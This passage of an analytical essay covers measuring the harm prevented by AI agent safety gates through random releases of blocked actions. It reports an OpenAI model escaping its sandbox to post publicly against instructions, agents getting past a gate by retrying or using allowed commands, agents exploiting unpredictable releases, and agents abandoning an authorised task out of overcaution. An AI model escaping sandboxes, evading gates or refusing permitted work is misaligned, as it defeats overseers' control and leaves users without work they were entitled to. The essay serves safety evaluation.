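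The paper describes its version of the estimator with predictions as identical to the doubly robust one. It also avoids giving a large weight to the many search pages that have no eligible advertisements, since their outcome would be the same whatever the reserve. A gate's deployer could do something similar when a flagged command is certain to fail, say because the file it would delete doesn't exist, and record zero harm without releasing the command.

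### Actions the holdout never releases

A further group, C, contains 300 flagged commands that would change a production database. The deployer refuses to release any of them, so $p_i$ is zero and $y_i/p_i$ is undefined. Statisticians say these actions lack *support*, or the design violates *positivity*.

The deployer can tell from the log only that between 0 and 300 of them would have been harmful. The estimate for all three groups is therefore a range from 1,300 to 1,600, plus the sampling error from groups A and B. Running the same holdout for ten years would make the estimates for groups A and B precise, but it would not narrow this range, because group C's harm rate could still be anything from 0% to 100%.

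Ranges like this are called worst-case bounds, and the economist Charles Manski developed much of the theory behind them. Zhao and colleagues apply his approach to changes to agents, assigning each unresolved run its lowest and highest feasible harm. They advise deployers to keep logs from the most permissive gate that is safe. A holdout provides part of the log a permissive gate would produce, while a strict gate stays in place.

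The range for group C is fairly narrow because each action can add at most one to a count. Losses are harder to bound. If a database command could cost up to $1 million, the holdout leaves the deployer with the same bounds it had at the start, $0 and $300 million.

Assumptions can narrow the range. If commands on a production database are at least as likely to be harmful as group B's actions, the minimum rises from 0 to about 120. This assumption seems plausible, but no release can test it. The improved estimators also make assumptions about group C, but less visibly. Applying the self-normalized average to all 12,300 actions gives about 1,332 harmful ones, because it assigns group C the average rate of the other two groups. For group C, the doubly robust formula relies on the model's predictions, with no released actions to correct them. Bottou and co-authors warn that normalizing by the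 weights gives wrong results when the data cover some areas poorly.

Their own solution also covers probabilities that are very small but not zero. They choose a maximum weight, drop every observation above it, and report worst-case bounds for the part they dropped. With a maximum of 50, the estimate for group A in the example stays at 500 harmful actions, give or take 190, while group B's count could be anything from 0 to 2,000. That would waste the 20 releases from group B, but it would be sensible if there were only one release.

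Running the same holdout for longer narrows the interval only by reducing the uncertainty about group A. If most of the width comes from the unexplored part, as it does here, the deployer has to raise the release probability in group B.

*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) automates that second remedy. Given old logs and a fixed number of new test runs, its procedure chooses runs that cover situations the agent will often encounter but the logs rarely contain. To measure the mismatch, it takes each pair of situation and action, squares the pair's frequency under the policy to be assessed, divides by its frequency in the old and new data combined, and sums the results. A pair that is common under the policy but almost absent from the data makes this sum very large, so the procedure sends test runs there first. The procedure gave more accurate estimates than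 the alternatives in two simulated tasks and with real driving logs from Waymo. The measure doesn't account for harm that a test run might do, which is reasonable in a simulator.

### When no released action does harm

If all 20 releases from group B had been harmless, every version of the estimator that uses no outside predictions would estimate group B's harm as zero. The variance formulas would also give zero for group B. So would the bootstrap, because every resampled log would contain 20 harmless releases from group B.

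Zero harms in 20 releases is still compatible with quite a high harm rate. If the true rate is $h$, the chance of $n$ harmless releases in a row is $(1-h)^n$. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-h)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad h=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30. For 20 releases, the rule gives a limit of 15%, while the exact limit is 13.9%, so up to 278 of the 2,000 actions in group B might have been harmful. To lower the limit to one in 1,000, the deployer would need 3,000 harmless releases, which is more than the number of actions in the group.

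Adding these limits together overstates how much harm is plausible. Say a deployer splits group A's 10,000 actions into ten types of 1,000, releases 50 of each, and sees no harm. The limit for each type is 6%, or 60 harmful actions, so the ten limits add up to 600. But if 600 of the 10,000 actions were harmful, 500 harmless releases in a row would be almost impossible. The limit calculated from all 500 releases together is about 0.6%, or 60 harmful actions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes more generally that combining such limits makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% implies.

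Using upper limits can also distort comparisons between groups. A type of action with 20 harmless releases is assigned a harm rate of 15%, so it looks three times as dangerous as group A, whose measured rate is 5%. A deployer who set thresholds this way would be strictest about the types of action it had tested least. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that such caution can backfire when the figures are used in further decisions. It recommends starting from an explicit estimate based on everything already known, and carrying the full uncertainty into those decisions. For a gate, that could mean starting from the harm rates of similar commands, although those rates can also be a wrong starting point.

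### Spending a loss budget

A deployer with a fixed budget for losses can choose the release probabilities that give the smallest error. Let $h_g$ be the harm rate in group $g$ and $L_g$ the loss from each harmful action. The expected loss from the holdout is

$$\sum_g N_g\,p_g\,h_g\,L_g.$$

If the aim is to count harmful actions using the known group sizes, the variance is

$$\sum_g N_g\,h_g(1-h_g)\left(\frac{1}{p_g}-1\right).$$

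A slight increase in $p_g$ reduces the variance at a rate of $N_gh_g(1-h_g)/p_g^2$ and increases the expected loss at a rate of $N_gh_gL_g$. At the best allocation, the last dollar must buy the same reduction in every group, or the deployer could do better by moving money between them. Dividing the first rate by the second gives $(1-h_g)/(p_g^2L_g)$, which therefore has to be equal across groups. It follows that

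$$p_g\propto\sqrt{\frac{1-h_g}{L_g}}.$$

Suppose a harmful action costs $100 in either group. The example's releases then have an expected cost of $3,300, and its probabilities are a poor choice because group A's is five times group B's, while the formula makes it only 1.26 times. With the same budget, the deployer would release about 2.9% of group A and 2.3% of group B. The expected number of harmful releases would still be 33, but the standard error would fall from 238 to 190.

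The formula also suggests that the release rate should fall more slowly than on Manapat's curve as the chance of fraud rises, if the frauds are all for similar amounts. $\sqrt{1-h}$ falls from 0.84 for payments with a 30% chance of fraud to 0.10 for payments with a 99% chance, so a company that releases a quarter of the first group should release about 3% of the second, rather than one in 10,000. The largest weight would then be around 33, and the estimates would be much steadier.

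If the aim is to estimate the total loss, the best allocation changes. With the simple estimator, the variance is $\sum_g N_gh_gL_g^2(1/p_g-1)$. The same argument leads to

$$p_g\propto\sqrt{L_g}.$$

The more severe the harm, the more often the deployer should release the action, because miscounting by one adds more error to the total when each harm is severe.

Now let a harmful action cost $100 in group A and $1,600 in group B. The original probabilities of 0.05 and 0.01 turn out to be almost exactly right for counting harms, and the expected loss is $15,300. The best plan for estimating the total loss has the same expected cost but looks very different:

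| | Plan for counting harms | Plan for totalling losses |
|---|---|---|
| Release probability, group A | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| Release probability, group B | 0.01 | 0.012 |
| Expected releases (A, B) | 500, 20 | 30, 24 |
| Standard error of the count | 238 | 447 |
| Standard error of the total loss | $450,000 | $415,000 |

The estimated total loss is $1.33 million, so both plans leave a lot of uncertainty about it. The second plan improves the loss estimate by only 8% and nearly doubles the error in the count. *Unequal probability sampling*, a textbook chapter, warns that the best probabilities for one variable may be far from the best for another. Most deployers will want to know both how many of the gate's blocks were correct and how much loss they prevented, so on these numbers the first plan is the better compromise.

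Both formulas depend on harm rates that the deployer doesn't know in advance. The deployer could start with rough guesses and revise the probabilities each month, as long as the log keeps the probability that applied to each action. The formulas limit the expected loss but not the loss from any single release.

### Rare and very large losses

If the loss from a harmful action in group B rises to $1 million and the budget stays at $15,300, the second formula gives group B a release probability of about one in 52,000. In more than 98% of holdouts, no harmful action from group B runs, and the group's estimated losses are zero. In about 1.5%, one does run and causes a $1 million loss, which is multiplied by a weight of 52,000 to give an estimate of $52 billion. The true figure is $800 million. The estimate is still unbiased, because the many zeros and the rare very large values average out to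 the true figure, but no single holdout will produce an estimate close to it.

Large weights are part of the cause, and the deployer can avoid them by releasing more actions. But a few very large losses can have the same effect even at moderate weights. Suppose that five of group A's 10,000 actions would each cost $1 million, $5 million in total, and the others would cost little. With a release probability of 0.05, there is a 77% chance that none of the five runs. The deployer then sees only small losses, so the estimate is far too low and its standard error is misleadingly small. There is a 20% chance that exactly one runs, which raises the estimate to about $20 million.

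Losses with this pattern have a *heavy tail*, meaning that rare, very large losses make up much of the total. A standard model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a loss above $y$ is proportional to $y^{-\zeta}$. If $\zeta$ is between 1 and 2, the average is finite but the variance is infinite, so the usual standard error is meaningless. The sample average still approaches the true average, but slowly. When $\zeta$ is 1.5, the typical error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of the usual four.

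Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, propose an estimator for heavy-tailed outcomes. Where $z_i$ is the weighted outcome of observation $i$, it is

$$-\frac{1}{c}\ln\frac{e^{-cz_1}+\dots+e^{-cz_n}}{n},\qquad c>0.$$

When $z_i$ is very large, $e^{-cz_i}$ is close to zero, so one huge value can barely change the estimate. In a test on a Pareto distribution with $\zeta=1.5$ and a true average of 1, using samples of ten and $c=0.1$, the estimator had a variance of 0.10, compared with 1.54 for the ordinary average. But it was biased, with estimates about 16% too low on average.

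The published variances for larger samples are probably running averages, in which each result was averaged with the results for all the smaller samples. The new estimator's variance should fall roughly in inverse proportion to the sample size, but the published values fall only from 0.104 at ten observations to 0.027 at 10,000, which matches what such averaging would produce. Undoing it gives the ordinary-average estimator a variance of about 0.11 at 10,000 observations, not the published 0.84. Its variance is also about 0.11 at 1,000, so ten times as much data made almost no difference in this simulation. The new estimator's bias doesn't shrink with more data either.

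That bias is awkward for measuring prevented harm because it understates rare, large losses. If nine of ten observations have no loss and one has a loss of 100, the average is 10, but the log-sum-exponential estimate with $c=0.1$ is 1.05. It would still be 1.05 if the loss were 1,000. That is sensible if the large value is a data error, one of the cases Behnamnia and colleagues consider. But if the loss is real, such as a deleted database, the estimate barely reflects the event that the gate exists to prevent. The paper lists several older methods that instead cap or shrink the weights. These help with large weights but mostly leave a very large loss at a moderate weight unchanged.

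Another approach is to extrapolate using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that fits a curve to the largest observed values and extends it to larger ones that have not yet occurred. *Estimation of Treatment Effects in Extreme and Unobserved Data* (2025) combines this theory with causal inference to estimate how a treatment changes rare, extreme outcomes, such as the damage from large wildfires and hurricanes. For a gate, the treatment could be letting an action run.

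*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies extreme value theory to AI agents. It scores how close a model comes to failure on each task. It then fine-tunes the model, rather than adjusting the forecast, so that scores on a few tasks accurately predict the model's worst performance on many.

Extrapolation needs a reasonable number of large losses, but the example has only 33 harmful releases of any size, so a curve fitted to the top tenth would be based on just three. Extrapolation also assumes that the worst losses follow the same pattern as the moderately bad ones. That assumption may hold for hurricanes but not for agents, whose worst actions may be of a completely different kind from their ordinary mistakes. For example, the loss from deleting a customer database can't be estimated from the losses from deleted branches, however many there are.

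A more modest option is to report two figures. The first is the total loss, estimated in the usual way but with each loss counted only up to a cap, say $10,000, so that no single loss can dominate the total. The second is how many losses above the cap there could have been. If none of group A's 500 releases cost more than $10,000, there could still be up to about 60 such actions among the 10,000 flagged, by the rule of three. If each could cost up to $1 million, the deployer can't use the holdout to confirm or rule out as much as $60 million of harm.

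## What changes when the blocked action belongs to an AI agent?

A declined payment is close to a single event, but an agent's action is one step in a sequence, and running or blocking it changes the later steps. If a deployer copies the payment design unchanged, the holdout may let through far more than its intended share of actions, and it may measure something other than the harm the gate prevents.

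### What the agent does after a refusal

Agents often retry a blocked action. In the *LEANGUARD* experiments, a gate that gave no reasons blocked 983 calls from 620 distinct actions. A gate that explained its refusals blocked 719 calls from 526 actions. Of these actions, 34 of the 620 and 48 of the 526 eventually ran because the agent met the missing requirement, for instance by getting the customer's confirmation. In those cases the block only delayed the action, and it prevented harm only if the action was dangerous because that step was missing.

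How long an agent persists after being blocked depends on the model. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company's earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox. A newer model, built for long tasks, often kept looking for a way out, and in one case found one after an hour. Other agents give up even when they could safely continue. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), Claude Code agents abandoned a harmless disk-space check because the server displayed a notice denying them access, even though their instructions said the owner had authorized the check.

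We therefore need to distinguish two quantities. The *action-level effect* of a block is the harm that the blocked action would do if it ran. The *task-level effect* is the harm over the whole task with the gate off, minus the harm with the gate on.

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a shared server. The agent proposes deleting a folder of test results, which would take a colleague five hours to regenerate. If the deletion runs, the agent has enough space and stops. If the gate blocks it, the agent looks for another way:

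| What the agent does after the block | Hours lost with the gate on | Task-level effect |
|---|---|---|
| Compresses some old logs | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Empties the same folder with a command the gate allows | 5 | 0 |
| Deletes backups that the gate doesn't recognize as important | 30 | −25 |

The action-level effect is five hours in every row. In the last one, the gate correctly blocks a harmful deletion and the team ends up worse off. A deployer who measured only what the released deletions did would never notice. (In sandbox experiments by Zhao and colleagues, treating every refusal as the end of the run made a retry gate look safer than it was.)

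The action-level effect can also be smaller than the harm the gate prevents. Suppose an agent copies a customer list to an empty folder and then sends the folder to an outside address, and the gate flags both steps. If the holdout releases only one step, nothing leaks, because either the sending is still blocked or the folder is empty. Each action therefore looks harmless by itself, even though the gate is preventing a leak. With a separate 1% draw for each step, both would run in only one such task in 10,000.

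### One exception, or no gate at all

Medical researchers have worked on a similar problem in *micro-randomized trials*, in which a phone app randomly decides, perhaps hundreds of times per person, whether to send a prompt such as a suggestion to go for a walk. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) defines the effect of each decision as an "excursion" from the trial's normal rule. The definition has to include a rule for any later prompts, since a prompt's effect may depend on whether more prompts follow it.

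Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, extends this idea from immediate outcomes, such as the number of steps a person takes in the next half hour, to outcomes at the end of the study. In one example, a first prompt has a direct benefit of $\beta_1$, but reduces by $\rho$ the chance that the person will be available for a second prompt. The second prompt would have a benefit of $\beta_2$, and the app sends it to an available person with probability $p$. The total effect of the first prompt is then

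$$\beta_1-p\,\rho\,\beta_2.$$

The answer depends on $p$, which the researchers chose. Releases have the same problem. If the deployer releases one action and leaves the gate on for the rest of the task, the experiment measures the effect of a single exception, and that effect can change with the release probability for later actions. A release may also finish the task, which prevents later flagged actions, while a block may lead to more of them.

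When Qian analysed a real trial of prompts to be physically active, early prompts seemed to do more for long-term habits than later ones. Blocking an agent's early actions may likewise matter more than blocking its later ones, because the agent has more steps left in which to react, but a study of walking isn't enough to establish this.

To measure what the gate as a whole prevents, the deployer has to release every flagged action in some randomly chosen tasks and none in the others. Tasks in which the gate flags nothing would go the same way in either group, so the analysis can leave them out. The deployer then calculates prevented harm as before, using whole tasks instead of single actions.

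For example, suppose 3,000 tasks contain a flagged action, and the deployer releases the action in 30 of them (1%) and blocks it in the rest. If the average harm is two hours in the released tasks and half an hour in the others, releasing the action in all 3,000 tasks would cause about 6,000 hours of harm, and blocking it in all of them would cause about 1,500. Blocking it in every task would therefore prevent about 4,500 hours of harm. The 1,500 hours include harm from whatever the agents did after being refused and from unfinished work.

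### Twenty attempts at 1%

Drawing once per task also solves the problem of repeated attempts. If every attempt gets its own draw with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts goes through is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each blocked attempt has an independent 1% chance of being released, the chance of at least one release is 3.0% over three attempts and 18.2% over 20. Auto mode brings the user back in after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. The most persistent agents are therefore the most likely to have an action released, and these may well be the agents the deployer most wants to stop.

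Separate draws for each retry also inflate the estimate. If an agent attempts the same deletion up to 20 times and stops once it succeeds, it has a 0.182 chance of deleting the branch. A successful attempt has a weight of 100, so the task adds 100 × 0.182, or about 18 deletions, to the estimate on average. Without the gate, the agent would have deleted the branch once. In the *LEANGUARD* experiments without explanations, there were about 1.6 blocked calls per distinct action on average, so separate draws could have overstated a count of harmful actions by more than half.

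With a single draw, the software decides whether to release or block the first flagged action and applies that decision to every later one in the task. Stripe releases whole payment sessions in the same way. But a user may start a new session after one fails, and separate draws for 20 sessions again bring the chance of at least one release to 18.2%. The deployer can instead draw once per customer for the whole experiment. The *unit of randomization*, meaning whatever gets a single draw, should be large enough to include the retries.

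Larger units mean fewer independent observations. If each unit contains $m$ flagged actions whose outcomes have a correlation of $r$, the variance of an estimated harm rate is roughly

$$1+(m-1)r$$

times what it would be for the same number of independently drawn actions. Suppose the 3,000 tasks contain four flagged actions each, with a correlation of 0.5. The factor is then 2.5. Releasing 1% of tasks lets about 120 flagged actions run, but they are worth only 48 independent ones. To match the precision of 120 independent releases, the deployer would have to release 2.5% of tasks and let 300 flagged actions run.

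Drawing by customer is harder still. If the same 12,000 actions come from 200 customers, a 1% draw selects two customers on average and has a 13% chance of selecting none. Those two customers could also suffer a lot of harm, since the gate would block nothing for them during the whole experiment. For most deployers, the task is probably the better unit if they can recognize a restarted task as the same one and keep its original draw.

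Whatever the unit, the analysis has to use it as well, so a bootstrap should resample whole tasks or customers rather than single actions.

### Shared files, shared accounts

Even whole tasks may not be independent, because an action released in one task can affect the outcome of another. Statisticians call this *interference*. Suppose the holdout releases a command that damages a shared database, and ten other agents then fail because they need the data. If those agents are in the group that stayed blocked, their losses count as harm that occurred with the gate on, so the comparison understates what the gate prevents. The comparison can also overstate it. A released agent might delete a folder before a blocked agent finds another way to delete it, which makes the blocked group look safer than it would have been on its own.

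Zhao and colleagues measured how much one agent's work can affect another's. In their sandbox, a first agent worked for up to seven steps, and a second took over its files for up to eight more. The second agent broke the sandbox's rules in 11.5% of these relays. When it started in a clean workspace instead, the rate was 17.8%. The inherited files made the second agent safer here, but a different first agent could leave files that make it more dangerous.

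One remedy is *cluster randomization*, which makes one random draw for each group of units that affect each other. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues tested it at Airbnb in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (2025). The company raised the fees it charged some hosts. When a host becomes more expensive, a guest may book a similar listing nearby, so some bookings move from the hosts with higher fees to the comparison group, which exaggerates the difference between the two.

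To measure how much interference between listings inflated the estimated effect, Holtz and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment at once. In a random quarter of the clusters of listings, they randomized each listing separately. In the rest, they gave all the listings in a cluster the same random assignment. With individual randomization, higher fees appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing. Cluster randomization removed 19.76% of that effect, leaving about 0.28. They regard the 19.76% as a minimum because some interference probably remained between clusters. They also warn that cluster randomization substantially reduces statistical power.

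For agents, a cluster might be all the tasks that use the same repository, database or cloud account. Shared resources are often easier to list than competing holiday homes, because permissions show which agents can reach which systems. But if every agent in a company can write to the same database, the whole company is one cluster.

When every unit in an experiment affects the others, the remaining option is to randomize by time. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, give the example of a ride-hailing company that wants to test a new pricing algorithm. If only some drivers get the new prices, their behaviour changes conditions for the others, so the company switches the whole city between the old and new prices at random. If each period lasts an hour, a two-week experiment has 336 periods. *Experimenting under Stochastic Congestion* (2023)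 notes that ride-sharing and delivery platforms have adopted this design, known as a *switchback*.

The difficulty is *carryover*, when one period's treatment still affects the next. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) describes a compromise between switching often, which balances the two groups over time, and making each period long enough for the previous one's effects to fade. The effect of surge pricing typically fades within an hour or two, according to Bojinov and colleagues. Holtz and colleagues consider switchbacks a poor fit for Airbnb because guests may return to the site for days or weeks before they book.

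Switchbacks could work for harms that pass quickly, such as an overloaded server, but not for lasting damage, because a deleted database doesn't come back when the gate is switched on again. An agent refused in one period might also try again in the next, which would put a single task in both groups. There would be little data, because at a 1% release probability only about three of the 336 hours would be release hours. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) points out that such experiments can yield many observations from relatively few independent assignments. The gate would also block nothing for anyone during each release hour, which seems too much risk for so little information.

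### If agents learn that blocks sometimes fail

Unlike a storm, an agent might behave differently because it is being measured. *KAIJU* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents execute, notes that error messages from blocked calls normally go back into the model's context, so the model can adapt its next attempt to what the gate rejected. The system it describes reports only a generic failure, so that it doesn't reveal the gate's criteria. This gives an honest agent less help in finding a safe alternative. In the *LEANGUARD* experiments, explanations reduced repeated blocked calls.

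If repeating a blocked action occasionally works, an agent that notices this has a reason to keep trying, and so does an attacker steering the agent. Both would then attempt dangerous actions more often than they would against a gate that never releases anything, so the holdout would cause some of the harm it was meant to measure. Zhao and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the agent does not anticipate a change to the gate, but they also found that merely announcing a gate changed how their agent behaved.

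The draw therefore has to be unpredictable from anything the agent or user can see. The deployer should generate it outside the agent's environment, keep the result there, and make a release look like any other approval. Rewording a command also can't be allowed to trigger a new draw, because each variation would then get another 1% chance of release, whatever unit of randomization the deployer had specified. The release probability should also stay fixed for the task, so that a rephrased action with a lower risk score doesn't get a better chance of release.

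If the gate draws once per task, it blocks or allows consistently throughout that task, which hides the pattern within it. An agent with memory across tasks could still notice the pattern, as could users who compare results. A future model could also learn from the logs, since training it on tasks that succeeded because of a release may reward persistence after a block. A developer can avoid this by keeping released tasks out of the model's training data. Payment companies do use their releases as training data, and a developer could still use released tasks to train the gate.

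### How long to watch

The deployer has to wait long enough for any harm to appear before counting a release as harmless. This *observation window* is fairly easy to set for payments, where Manapat allows about 60 days for disputes. It is harder to set for agents, because their actions have no equivalent of a chargeback. A failed server may be obvious within a minute, but a colleague might notice a missing branch only after a holiday, and a thief might use an exposed password a year later.

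Past incidents can help estimate how many harms will come to light after the observation period. If 80% of known incidents with a certain type of action came to light within 30 days, then 20 harms observed in that time suggest about 25 in total. If all 40 known incidents came to light within 30 days, up to about 7% of harms could still take longer, by the rule of three. Both calculations rely on incidents that were discovered and traced to the agent, so they probably underestimate the delay. For an incident such as a leaked password, the deployer may do better to record the exposure itself and estimate the later loss separately.

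The window should start at the first flagged action and be the same length for released and blocked tasks. Ending it when the agent finishes could bias the comparison for or against the gate. For example, a released task might finish in two minutes while a blocked one continues for an hour and has more time to go wrong. The log should also record when each harm occurred, since a block can't prevent damage from earlier steps. In one of the tests by Zhao and colleagues, the highest harm rate they couldn't rule out for a stopping gate was 6.4% with this information and 15.9% without it. Actions released less than 30 days ago should be left out of a 30-day result, or the harm rate will look too low.

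Undoing an action doesn't necessarily end its effects. An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox to publish a result on a public benchmark's code repository, although it had been told to post only to the company's internal chat. Staff quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, a model from another company. The post spread a training technique, which did no obvious damage. But a password or customer list could spread the same way, and a deployer that watched only its own systems would record the action as harmless.

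## Why do irreversible harms rule the method out?

A holdout produces information by allowing some harm to happen. That can be acceptable for payments, because the loss has a known limit and someone can return the money afterwards.

An *irreversible action* is one whose effects nobody can undo or fully make up for within the time that matters. If an agent destroys the only copy of a customer database, the deployer can pay compensation but can't return the records, and it may not have known what they were worth. Lowering the release probability makes such a loss less likely, but doesn't make it easier to repair or cap its size.

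A small enough payment might still be worthwhile, so it matters how much damage a useful measurement takes.

### Fifteen databases

Suppose 4% of the flagged actions of some kind would destroy production data (the live data a business runs on). The deployer wants to estimate that rate to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of releases it needs is

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times 0.04\times 0.96}{0.02^2}\approx 369.$$

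The deployer would destroy about 15 production databases (4% of 369) to learn that the rate is between 2% and 6%.

The bill is no smaller when the harm is rarer. If the true rate is $h$ and the deployer wants a margin of error equal to a fraction $r$ of it, the expected number of destroyed databases is

$$nh=\frac{1.96^2(1-h)}{r^2}.$$

For small $h$, this depends almost entirely on $r$. Estimating the rate to within half its true value means losing about 15 databases, and estimating it to within a quarter means losing about 60, whether the rate is 4% or 4 in 10,000. At the lower rate, the deployer has to release more actions to reach the same relative margin, and loses about as many databases in the process.

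The deployer could stop at the first destroyed database, which would come after 25 releases on average, but would then have lost a database and learned very little about the harm rate. If the loss came on the 25th release, the 95% interval for that rate would run from 0.1% to 14%.

Cleverer stopping rules don't help much either. Zhao and colleagues give a lower limit on the average number of independent live runs that any valid test needs to certify that a harm rate is below a ceiling. Let $q$ be the true rate, $q^\star$ the ceiling, $\alpha$ the permitted chance of certifying wrongly, and $1-\beta$ the required chance of certifying when the rate really is $q$. The limit is

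$$\frac{\mathrm{kl}(1-\beta,\alpha)}{\mathrm{kl}(q,q^\star)},\qquad \mathrm{kl}(a,b)=a\ln\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

For a true rate of 4%, a ceiling of 6%, $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.1$, it comes to 595 releases, or about 24 destroyed databases.

The result might not affect what the deployer does. Suppose a lost database costs $1 million and a mistaken block wastes $20 of staff time. Blocking is then worthwhile if more than about one in 50,000 of the blocked actions would destroy a database. The deployer would keep the gate whether the rate was 2%, 6%, or a hundredth of either. An insurer might still want the exact rate to set a premium, but that would not justify destroying 15 databases.

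### The value of waiting

Economists have a theory of why irreversible decisions deserve extra caution. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the development of wild land and showed that keeping an option open has a value of its own when one expects to learn more. Henry published a similar idea the same year. The OECD defines this value, called *quasi-option value*, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

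*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) works through a two-period version. Suppose a government could dam a valley, with invented numbers for the payoffs. Building now earns 10 in the first period. In the second period, the dam is equally likely to be worth 100 or −80, depending on how valuable the undammed valley turns out to be. If the government waits, it can build in the second period instead.

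| | Nothing learned in between | True value learned in between |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 + 50 − 40 = 20 | 20 |
| Wait | 50 − 40 = 10 | 50 |

A government that expects to learn nothing should build now, because building now is worth 20 and waiting is worth 10. If it will learn the true value in time, it should wait and build only in the good case, which is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50. The information therefore raises the value of waiting from 10 to 50, and this increase of 40 is the quasi-option value.

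This always favours waiting, but the gain from acting now can outweigh it. If building now earned 60 in the first period, it would be worth 70 in total and the government should go ahead. Arrow and Fisher themselves said that irreversibility is not a sufficient reason to hold back. They treated it as reducing the benefits of acting, which people then weigh against the costs as usual. So even at its best, the theory gives a reason not to release irreversible actions, but not a decisive one.

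It isn't obvious that the theory applies to a holdout. The government in the example learns the valley's value whether or not it builds, while a holdout produces information only by letting the harmful action run. Blocking an action does usually keep open the option of running it later, since the deployer can run a blocked deletion tomorrow. But if the gate stops an agent from shutting down a process that is corrupting a database, the data may be gone before anyone overrules the block.

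Fisher and Hanemann call this *dependent learning*. They accept that if development is the only way to learn its effects, the case for some development becomes stronger. Their example is oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to sell. By that logic, option value would be an argument for the holdout.

They say that the practical importance of this depends on whether acting is the only way to learn, and on how much action is needed. For a gate, both considerations mostly favour blocking. An engineer can list what a deletion command would remove, check for a separate backup, and ask the owner whether anyone needs the data, all without running the command. Fisher and Hanemann make the same point about conservation, where biologists can study a plant's medicinal properties without anyone clearing the land.

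An early model of dependent learning assumed that even a little development reveals everything. An exploratory well comes fairly close to that. Destroying one database reveals what one command did but hardly anything about the next, which is why the calculation above needs 369 releases.

Dependent learning better describes harms that no inspection can reveal, such as what a stranger would do with a leaked customer list, and nobody can undo those harms either.

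### What a safe holdout leaves out

A deployer could make the holdout safe by releasing only actions that it knows how to reverse, but the holdout would then omit much of what the gate is meant to block. Anthropic designed auto mode to block actions that are "irreversible, destructive, or aimed outside your environment".

Excluding irreversible actions might leave little to test, judging by Anthropic's default block rules. Some of them cover overwriting a repository's history, deleting cloud storage in bulk, and sending internal data to outsiders, all of which can be permanent. Another covers disabling logs, and switching a log back on doesn't recover the events it missed. Rules against skipping code review are better candidates for a holdout because a team can usually revert a bad change, though customers may have used the faulty version by then. Anthropic also says the classifier should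 never approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, a rule that random releases would contradict. Users who want to do this have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Here is an invented example of how much harm this could leave unmeasured. A gate flags 10,000 actions:

| | Flagged | Share harmful | Loss from each | Prevented loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible actions | 9,700 | 5% | $100 | $48,500 |
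| Commands on production databases | 300 | 4% | $1 million | $12 million |

The holdout can cover 97% of the flagged actions, but those actions account for only 0.4% of the prevented loss. The database commands have a release probability of zero, so the deployer has only worst-case bounds for them.

The losses measured for reversible actions don't show how large the losses from irreversible ones would be. When someone can undo an action, the harm the holdout records is mostly the work of undoing it, such as half an hour spent restoring a branch. For an irreversible action, the harm is the loss of the thing itself. The holdout's data would come from the low end of the severity scale that Anthropic uses to grade sessions, where overwriting a scratch file is a 0, but would be used to draw conclusions about the high end, where deleting rows from a production database is a 7 and leaking a company's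 entire source code is a 10.

The harm rate for reversible actions may not carry over to irreversible ones either. Engineers may give agents narrower access to production systems, which would make harmful commands rarer there. A gate may also flag almost anything that touches production, and so be mistaken most of the time. But more people depend on production data, so a deletion that would be harmless elsewhere may hurt someone. I see no way to tell from reversible actions which of these effects is largest.

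The gate's errors may also differ between the two groups. In most of the missed actions Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. How often that happens probably depends on how people phrase requests about production systems.

Kozodoi and colleagues could check their corrections for rejected loan applicants only because their data included loans approved at random. A deployer could check an extrapolation to irreversible actions in the same way only by releasing some of those actions.

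### Irreversibility by degrees

The discussion so far has treated actions as either reversible or not, but one could object that most fall somewhere in between. Several recent papers, including *Can You Undo It?* (2026), classify agents' actions by reversibility. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action reversible if a second action exactly cancels its effect, and irreversible if no compensation exists or the cost of compensating is prohibitive.

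*POLAR* (2026), which describes a system for preventing risky tool calls, scores actions from 0 to 1 by how well they can be undone. An action with an exact inverse gets its full weight. If the inverse works only under some condition, the action gets its full weight while the condition holds and 0 otherwise (an example might be a booking that can be cancelled until Friday). If compensation leaves part of the loss in place, the score falls by that part, so an action with a full weight of 1 and a remaining loss of 0.3 gets 0.7. Actions that permanently use something up, or have effects outside the system, get 0.

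The objection is right that a deployer shouldn't exclude an action just because it is called a deletion. Some deletions are easy to reverse, and adding a delay or a backup can make others easy to reverse too. But with a score of 0.7, $300,000 of a $1 million loss is still unrecoverable. The deployer needs to know how much can't be recovered and how long it takes to recover the rest.

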